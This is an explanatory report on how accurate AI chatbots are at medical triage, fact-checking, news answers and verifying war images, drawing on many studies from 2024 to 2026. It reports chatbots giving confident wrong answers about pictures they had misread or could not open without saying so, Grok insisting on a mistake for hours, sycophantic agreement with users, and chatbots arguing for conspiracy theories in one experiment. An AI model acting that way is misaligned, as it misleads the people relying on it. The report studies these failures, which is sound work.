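Every failure in the last row was advice to see a doctor the same day, so the row doesn't establish that the models do worst in the most natural setting. The scale had no same-day option. The judges, which were themselves language models, had to count this advice as either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now", and they chose the first. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain sign appeared, which a letter on the scale can't express. Same-day care may still be too slow for some of these patients, but advising it is a different mistake from telling them to wait two days.

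In another of the team's tests, on a single asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely and in none when it had to pick a lettered option. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. A headline figure for how often AI misses an emergency can therefore depend on the answer format, the model tested and a handful of cases.

Results also vary widely in other recent tests. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% to 6.7% of simulated psychiatric emergencies, depending on the analysis. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on three models' answers to questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and many answers were accurate and safe, but all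 three models made major safety errors, especially in the most acute cases.

None of these tests included members of the public trying to describe their own symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Before a model receives a test case, somebody has already turned a patient's worry into an orderly description, which is much of what a doctor does in a consultation. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested models on some of that work by having them question a simulated patient, and gave junior hospital doctors the same task. On 60 difficult cases, the doctors correctly diagnosed 48% and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer exchanges. The size of the doctors' advantage is uncertain because simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford experiment, but the result suggests that the models were worse at getting the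 information needed for a diagnosis.

Developers can train or instruct an assistant to ask more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 Americans asked two assistants their own health questions, and one of the assistants also asked about their situation as it answered. They preferred that assistant and talked to it for longer. Their preference doesn't show that they were better informed afterward, and laypeople's ratings of medical answers are a weak guide to quality.

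A much larger trial in China could show more. Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed the study, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. According to the description on Veeva, one group first answered a question about diagnosis and urgency unaided, then consulted the Chinese model DeepSeek and answered again. The other group used a search engine. Unlike the Oxford experiment, this design measures how much each tool changes an answer. However, the researchers excluded people who answered "don't know" and anyone who finished in under three minutes with a search engine or under six with DeepSeek. These rules remove some of the hurried and uncertain users who may be most likely to go wrong outside a trial.

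## How accurate AI checks are, compared with fact-checkers and search

When good evidence about a claim already exists, researchers can compare a chatbot's verdict with a professional fact-checker's.

In the latest version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared Grok 3, a model from early 2025, with three hired fact-checkers on 188 posts that X users had asked about. Grok 3 gave the same rating as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

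These figures are agreement rates, the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict, so they don't measure how often Grok is wrong. When two checkers differ, either may be right, or careful people could reasonably rate the post either way. Treating every disagreement as an error would turn Grok's 57.9% agreement rate into a 42% error rate, but it would also give the fact-checkers an error rate of about 41%. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers is too small to mean much, since a sample of 188 posts has a margin of error of about 7 points.

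The rating scale also affects the result, because a scale with more ratings produces more near misses, which count as disagreements. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared Grok with Perplexity on posts that both bots had rated. The bots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. Only 13.6% of the time was a post rated "true" by one and "false" by the other, and the remaining third were milder differences. Ratings between true and false seem to cause much of the disagreement. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge posts that Grok had rated as mixed. Perplexity could settle 167 of them, and it rated 100 of those accurate.

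A simple model shows how far disagreement among the fact-checkers holds down Grok's score. Assume that every post has one correct rating out of three, that each fact-checker finds it with probability p, and that mistakes fall evenly on the other two ratings. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both make the same mistake:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 59.3% then means that each fact-checker is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect checker would agree with them only about 75% of the time. Grok agreed with them 57.9% of the time, which would make it right on about 73% of posts. That figure is only an illustration, because the model assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often than their agreement suggests.

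### The bot and the model behind it

The earlier version, from February 2026, reported worse results for the public bots. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API, the direct connection that software developers use, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot did, at rates that weren't significantly different from the 64.0%.

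Several things could explain why the same company's AI gave different results. A company can run one version of a model on its social network and offer developers another. It can also give the bot extra instructions, such as to keep replies short. The bot answers within seconds, whereas researchers may send the same post to the API months later, when more evidence is online. The bot also replies in prose, which somebody has to turn into a rating, while researchers using an API can ask for a rating directly.

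Testing through an API can also make an assistant look less accurate than it is. Full Fact couldn't tell which versions people get in apps, so it tested three Gemini models through the API. After Full Fact contacted Google about the models' errors, Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims on its website.

### Matching PolitiFact's ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked it to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information".

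The OpenAI models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a web-search version of each, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Google's were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Lite, Flash Thinking and Pro. DeepSeek's were V3 and R1, and Meta's were three sizes of Llama 3.2. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores high only if, for each of the six ratings, it finds most of the claims that PolitiFact gave that rating and seldom applies the rating to other claims. PolitiFact rated 31% of the claims "False", so a program that always answered "False" would match PolitiFact more often than GPT-4o did without web search, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08.

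The table shows results for eight of the setups, first on their own and then with six summaries of PolitiFact articles to consult.

| Model | Macro F1 alone | Same rating as PolitiFact, alone | Macro F1 with summaries | Same rating, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 20% | 0.38 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 26% | 0.89 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 31% | 0.89 | 85% |
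| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 32% | 0.88 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 29% | 0.87 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 27% | 0.90 | 86% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 42% | 0.91 | 87% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 77% | 0.92 | 92% |

Reasoning added only 0.06 to macro F1 on average. Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered Gemini's. The Gemini models rarely cited a web page, which suggests they made little use of search.

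The low scores without search understate how well the models separate basically true claims from false ones, because confusing "Mostly False" with "False" counts as a complete miss. DeVerna and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the researchers merged the ratings into true and false. On the full scale, it correctly labelled only 10% of the "True" claims and 47% of the "Mostly True" ones.

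With the summaries, macro F1 rose by an average of 233% in relative terms, mostly from very low starting points, while GPT-4o with web search gained only 21%. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the one for the claim in question about 98% of the time, so the models mainly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their test supports the point about access, but it can't show how well the models would weigh evidence that came without a verdict.

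The web-search results have a milder version of the same problem, since 46% of the answers from GPT-4o with web search linked to the PolitiFact article that the researchers used to score them. An assistant that finds a sound fact-check and reports it correctly still serves the person asking, but its accuracy then depends on somebody having checked the claim. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others.

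The models were also poor at detecting when they lacked evidence. They usually labelled fewer than one claim in ten "not enough information", and often applied the label to the wrong claims.

The sources that the GPT models cited were nearly all credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but they leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The researchers judged a site's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter, which describes its audience and not necessarily its content. Still, a conservative who doubts a verdict may not find its sources persuasive.

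### Chatbots against search results

NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex).

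| | Number examined | Failed to challenge the false story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | More often than the search pages |

One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out the mistake. This was a harder test than asking who had shelled the monastery, because AI assistants tend to agree with users.

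The standard for passing was low for both tools. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, though the reader would still have had to pick that link. Chatbots clearly debunked the story in about 135 of their 180 answers, or three-quarters. About 33 other answers neither debunked it properly nor failed outright. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention that it had found no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped before then would have been misinformed.

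The difference between 7% and 15% is also less certain than it may look from the number of answers, because there were only 15 stories. If all four search engines failed on both questions about a single story, that would produce eight failures. Few Americans use Yandex, and the gap between chatbots and Google alone could be smaller. All the stories were also false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly.

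AI summaries did poorly overall, but results differed widely between companies. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the story. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. Google objected that many of the failed responses still offered useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second point is fair, since few people ask about a petition in Taiwan. But the test shows how the tools handle a claim when somebody is actively spreading falsehoods about it, which is a situation people checking political claims often face.

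All the questions were in English. NPR also cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied how assistants handle news in general. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant problem.

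Of the answers, 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, though people sometimes quote the 45% figure as the share that were false. Problems with sources were more common, at 31%, and even a correct answer can have a source that doesn't support it. Fewer answers, 14%, lacked important context.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
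| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the average a lot, and the combined figure for the other three is about 34%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The design probably produced more sourcing problems than an ordinary user would see. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, which made it easy for the assistant to credit them with something they hadn't published. They also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with assistants for audiences and want stricter rules for AI companies.

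When problems with sources are excluded, the assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Significant problems appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 18% of those about whether Turkey is in the EU. The share rose to 38% for "Is climate change getting better?" and 40% for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, questions that require interpreting evidence or attributing opinions. The assistants also had trouble with stories that were still changing. People who check a claim often ask about something disputed, so the World Cup results may overstate how well the assistants check claims.

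The BBC had run an earlier round of the study alone. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% by mid-2025. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants produced the answers. Given how fast the BBC's figure fell, the 45% figure is a poor estimate for current assistants.

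Later research suggests that weak sourcing remains common. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. The problem seems far worse in a study for *The New York Times*, cited by States United, in which sources didn't support between 37% and 56% of AI Overviews, depending on the model.

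The two results may be closer than they look, because one counts claims and the other seems to count whole answers. If each claim has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one such claim is:

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This comes to about 38% for an answer with four claims and 56% for one with seven. The studies used different questions and methods, so the close match is partly luck, but longer answers do have more chances to contain an error.

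### Election answers that leave things out

States United, an American organisation that works on elections, tested AI answers to practical questions such as how to register and who is running for governor. In autumn 2025, it found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers.

Part of Google's improvement comes from a change in format. On about 2 February, its AI began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong. The two rounds also covered different states and questions. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers, and States United found no errors in them, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

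ChatGPT's omissions were a bigger problem. Its list of candidates was incomplete in 88.9% of answers about the race for governor, 35.7% about attorney general and 28.6% about secretary of state. The lists for governor were incomplete mainly because Arizona had at least nine declared candidates and more were still filing. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. Google's AI mentioned it in 55.6% of its written summaries and in none of its lists of links.

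These were requests for information, but omissions can also mislead someone who is checking a claim. A person who has heard that a minor candidate is running, and doesn't find the name in ChatGPT's list, may wrongly conclude that the claim is false. Testing only for false statements would miss this problem, because every name in the list would be correct.

Other tests of election answers have had much worse results. In early 2024, experts at a workshop covered by PBS rated more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a later test that also found many errors. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error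 in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The most likely reason these tests had worse results is their choice of questions. A registration deadline has one official answer on a government website, while a question about election news may involve many details and no single source to check them against.

### How far to trust each verdict

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how far to trust a particular verdict, which also depends on what people ask about. Take a checker that is right about 85% of true claims and 85% of false ones, and always answers either "true" or "false". The 85% is an invented figure, chosen to make the arithmetic clear. If people bring it 1,000 doubtful claims, the results depend on how many of the claims are true:

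| | Half the claims are true | One claim in ten is true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it calls true | 425 of 500 | 85 of 100 |
| False claims it calls true | 75 of 500 | 135 of 900 |
| Chance that a "true" verdict is right | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% | 85 ÷ 220 = 39% |
| Chance that a "false" verdict is right | 425 ÷ 500 = 85% | 765 ÷ 780 = 98% |

A checker that judges 85% of true claims and 85% of false claims correctly makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 claims, whatever share of them is true. But when only one claim in ten is true, most of its "true" verdicts are wrong, because it labels 135 of the 900 false claims "true" and only 85 of the 100 true ones. Its "false" verdicts are almost always right.

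Requests on X look more like the left-hand column, since about half of the questioned posts with a clear verdict seem to be true. The right-hand column is closer to what professional fact-checkers choose to investigate, and to what someone asks if they mostly use a chatbot to check wild rumours. That person has reason to be wary when the chatbot confirms one.

For people who distrust sound advice, the "false" verdicts are the unreliable ones. If nine in ten of the claims they check are true, the same checker's "false" verdicts are right only 39% of the time. A pregnant woman who checks every recommendation her doctor makes, for example, would do well to get a second opinion before acting on a "false" verdict.

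The calculation is simpler with odds. A "true" verdict from this checker multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. If one claim in ten is true, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 0.63 to 1, which is the 39% in the table. If a second checker of the same quality also says "true", and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds multiply by 5.7 again and the chance rises to 78%. Chatbots that rely on the same web pages don't make independent mistakes, so asking a second one adds less than this, and reading the source may add more than asking another chatbot.

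## Breaking news, war and faked images

In the first hours after an event, there may be no good source. An assistant that searches the web then finds far more unchecked posts than reports from people who have checked something. Morgan Wack's research, described by NPR, found more errors in those conditions.

Pictures make checking harder because a checker has to find out where a picture came from as well as what it shows. A video of a burning building can be real but come from another city and another year.

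War is also the most common topic in Wack and Warren's sample of fact-checking requests on X. They note that when demand is high, Grok now replies only to paying subscribers, so some people who ask during a big event may get no answer.

### One airport video, 312 replies

When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, X users could ask Grok, a public chatbot, about what they were seeing, which few people could do in earlier wars. DFRLab collected the roughly 450,000 posts Grok made in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, and used a language model to identify the nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those concerned misinformation and verification.

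Grok contradicted itself about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted the video tagged Grok and challenged people to check it with the bot. Grok called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some replies said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

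If each reply had an independent 34% chance of accepting the damage as real, the chance that two users would get opposite verdicts was:

2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.45

Asking twice would therefore have exposed the problem nearly half the time. It would also have produced two wrong answers about 12% of the time, so getting the same verdict twice doesn't prove it is right. Mike Caulfield told NPR that a better follow-up is to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and summarise them.

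Accurate news can make a fake more convincing. Grok wrongly identified another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate but didn't establish that the video was real.

DFRLab also found that Grok responded consistently to a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok said it couldn't verify this. DFRLab looked closely at only a few such cases, and the 31% figure covers one video, not the whole war.

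### The Chinese cargo planes

On 14 June, Jackson Hinkle, a pro-Iran commentator in Florida, posted that China had sent Iran a cargo jet of military aid. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* reports that the post drew 688,300 views. The evidence was a screenshot from Flightradar24, a flight-tracking website, showing a plane icon over Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline that regularly flies to China and has a Chinese state airline as a minority owner.

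The icon showed an estimated position. When an aircraft leaves the area that Flightradar24 covers, the site estimates its position along the shortest route over the globe. The site reminded users on 15 June that these estimates may be inaccurate, Air Cargo News reported. Cargolux denied the same day that any of its flights used Iranian airspace, according to Chronicle.lu. A good explanation was therefore public about a day after Hinkle's post.

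The claim kept spreading anyway. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au repeated it. On X, Perplexity's account cited "multiple credible reports" that a Chinese cargo plane had landed in Iran, and Grok's account suggested that the plane was carrying military equipment or sanctioned goods.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, asked 11 leading chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed Chinese planes taking military aid to Iran, six days after that claim first appeared. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Talbot and Olson, who work for NewsGuard, blame news coverage for flooding search results with the falsehood. NewsGuard rates *The Telegraph* 75 out of 100 for reliability and News.com.au 100, so an assistant that trusted well-rated outlets over an airline's denial would have been misled, as many human readers probably were.

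NewsGuard's staff looked up the flight numbers in the screenshots. They also emailed Flightradar24, which the chatbots couldn't do, and the company confirmed that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace.

Across all the claims in that month's test, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 28% of 330 answers and gave no useful answer in another 12%. NewsGuard adds these together for a "fail rate" of 40%. That seems harsh, because "I can't confirm this" may be the best possible answer to an hour-old rumour. Euronews (2025) reported a later round in September, in which the chatbots no longer declined to answer and an average of about 35% of answers contained a false claim. The fail rate had fallen even though a larger share of answers were false. That share ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Pi, a much less popular chatbot.

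### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the opening wave, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 160 people, most of them children.

Real footage of the school soon circulated, and people asked Grok about it. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, tracked its answers about one video. Grok first attributed it to a 2014 attack in Pakistan. On 1 March it told other users that the video was from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later that day it told some that it was from Minab after all. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes a similar error with pictures of rows of fresh graves for the victims, which Grok said were taken in Jakarta.

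Social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake image, relying on Grok's wrong answer that it was old. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes RTVE's fact-checkers, who complained that Grok "insisted on its mistake" for hours. The news agency Efe had the same problem with a video. A columnist for the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) observed that Grok's correction never went viral and the false answer kept circulating.

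People doubted the pictures even without a chatbot. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) describes how some Iranian opposition accounts labelled a photograph of the graves AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic, but until then the victims' side had to prove that the deaths were real.

Full Fact recorded the opposite error on the same subject, when Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Making an assistant more suspicious of such pictures would help it catch fakes like this one, but would also make the mistakes about the real graves more likely.

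The language of the question mattered too. When users asked in English about a video of missiles raining down, Grok identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and the video had clear signs of AI generation. Alex Mahadevan told ASL19 that Grok's guess about what an image shows depends partly on the wording of the question. He suggests asking it to describe only what is visible, read out any text and list what is unclear, instead of asking "is this real?"

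ASL19 chose these examples because they were mistakes, so its review can't show how often Grok was wrong. ASL19 also publishes Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site that began verifying the Minab footage within hours of the strike. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts three mentions of the site in Grok's replies on 27 February, 147 the next day and 214 on 1 March. That weekend, some of Grok's replies directed users to sound fact-checks, while others wrongly placed the school in Pakistan or Kabul.

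### Reading a picture and tracing it

A reverse image search turns a picture into a digital fingerprint, based on its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for copies. Most chatbots in a 2025 test instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). This can lead to errors because many pictures can fit the same description. A photograph of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, taken after an earthquake in Morocco, was misidentified as showing a kitchen in wartime Ukraine. Grok identified a photograph of a flood in Valencia as Venice because somebody in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

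The test used ten photographs by professional photojournalists, and only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. That standard is strict, since a person who doubts a flood picture rarely needs the photographer's name. The models did better on place than on date or photographer. GPT-5, new at the time, got all three right a little over a quarter of the time, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. Every model called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated.

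Working from visual clues is useful when a picture is too new to have earlier copies that a reverse search could find. A model may also recognise a road sign or a style of building that a human checker would miss.

Recognising an AI-made video is a separate skill, which three popular chatbots mostly lacked in January 2026. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of false claims. They asked the chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, then repeated the test after removing Sora's visible watermark, which free tools can do.

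| Chatbot | Failed with the watermark | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The test included no real videos. Refusals counted as failures, but most failures were confident denials that the videos were AI-generated. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers included that caveat in only 2.5% of the tests.

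### Full Fact's 39 errors

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims the reporters were checking. They asked just before publishing their articles and again afterwards. Over five months, they found 39 major errors in the answers.

The published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. One entry can cover several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Of the 33 early entries, 27 concern pictures or video. In 14 of those, the image was fabricated or edited. In the other 13, the models misidentified real footage or a clip from a video game or television series. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

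OpenAI objects that Full Fact tested its model through the API, which isn't what ordinary ChatGPT users get, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is serious, because a model that can't open a link has no access to the picture, so its answer reveals little about how well it interprets images. Someone who uploads a screenshot may get a better answer. But when a model can't access a picture, its answer should disclose that. ChatGPT instead matched the Glasgow fire to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv.

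Google complains that Full Fact used out-of-date models through a developer channel. That is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to Google's newest generation at the time and appears in seven of the 33 early entries. Google says the Gemini website later debunked the same claims, but Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so that result doesn't show what Gemini would have answered earlier. X didn't reply to Full Fact.

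Given these objections, the 39 errors can't be used to rank the companies' products or to estimate how often app users get a wrong answer. But the objections don't account for the models' confident answers about pictures they had misread or perhaps never seen.

Models often corrected their answers after fact-checkers published their findings. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once Full Fact's article was out. With a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models did not. Five of the six errors made after publication were repeats of earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

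### Live search and labels

Chatbots have become much better at answering questions about news that reporters have already covered. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually less than a day old. Four of the six scored above 90%, whereas the best earlier systems reached 70% to 80% on comparable tests. Without web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%.

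Those scores come from favourable conditions. When the researchers removed the answer options, the best systems lost 11 to 13 points. When they added a false detail to the question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. More than 70% of errors arose because the chatbot failed to find the right source. Every question was also based on a published BBC article, and no such article exists in the first hour of a rumour.

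Chatbots also need to search the web to answer questions about breaking news. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that the user had probably come across misinformation, although plenty of reporting existed by then. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the first answer was wrong because ChatGPT hadn't run a search. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

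The main improvement for images is in labelling. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's images would carry two marks. One is signed metadata, which is attached to the file and records where it came from, but a screenshot can remove it. The other is SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which survives more kinds of editing. OpenAI also offers a public tool that looks for both marks. It now covers images, audio and PDFs, but OpenAI doesn't list video.

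A watermark can expose a fake, as when RTVE's fact-checkers used Google's detector on a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that an Iranian embassy had posted. But the detector couldn't have confirmed that the photograph of the graves in Minab was real, because an image without a watermark may have lost it or come from another company's program. Labels also wouldn't have helped with the 13 entries on Full Fact's list where the footage wasn't fabricated.

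### What human checkers did in the same hours

Journalists in the EBU's network located the Minab school by comparing satellite images with eyewitness videos and with Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. Five days into the war, they still reported that the origin of the attack was unknown. In another case, Gemini and Copilot both called a picture of a protest genuine, but AFP (2025) found that somebody had made it with Gemini.

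People also misjudge pictures. DW reports that AI-manipulated images from an Iranian agency reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through a chain of reputable photo agencies.

The larger difficulty is the number of questions. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the 40 days of the 2026 war, a little over two a day. In the 2025 war, Grok was posting roughly 16,000 replies a day about misinformation and verification, going by DFRLab's figures. Many of those replies concerned the same few videos, so a single fact-check could serve thousands of people if they, or the bot, found it in time. Community Notes usually take hours to appear, so people who wanted an answer sooner could realistically only ask Grok, search for themselves or wait.

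## What an AI verdict does to people's beliefs

People can ignore a correct verdict or accept a wrong one, so an assistant's accuracy alone doesn't determine what its users believe. DeVerna and colleagues, Renault and colleagues, and He, Horne and Nevo (*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 2026) gave people AI verdicts on political claims and measured the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) had chatbots argue both for and against such theories. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines.

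| Experiment | Participants | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 2,159 Americans | Judge 40 political headlines | The same headlines with no check | Discernment 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's verdicts (could be chance), 18.1 points higher with human checks |
| Renault and colleagues | 1,592 Americans | Read fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity | Effects of professional fact-checks in other studies | About the same |
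| He and colleagues | 705 Americans | Check eight headlines with a chatbot | The same people's earlier ratings | Correct verdicts moved trust by 0.8 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2,044 believers in a conspiracy theory | Discuss the theory with a chatbot | A chat about something else | Belief fell by about 20% |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | 3,996 Americans unsure about a theory | Discuss it with a chatbot | A chatbot arguing the other side | Similar shifts in both directions with most models |
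| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 UK residents | Research two political issues with a chatbot | Research with a search engine | No meaningful difference |

The results are on different scales, so the last column can't rank the experiments.

### Why ChatGPT's verdicts didn't help

DeVerna and colleagues showed all participants the same 40 real headlines about American politics. They asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Another group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person.

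ChatGPT 3.5 caught most of the false headlines but confirmed very few of the true ones:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Truth discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see these answers than in the control group. Allowing for sampling error, the effect could range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9. The verdicts therefore very probably did little to improve discernment, though they may not have reduced it.

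Six headlines account for most of the loss. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over the 20 headlines of each kind, the loss of discernment from these six was:

(4 ÷ 20) × 12.75 + (2 ÷ 20) × 9.12 = 2.55 + 0.91 = about 3.5 points

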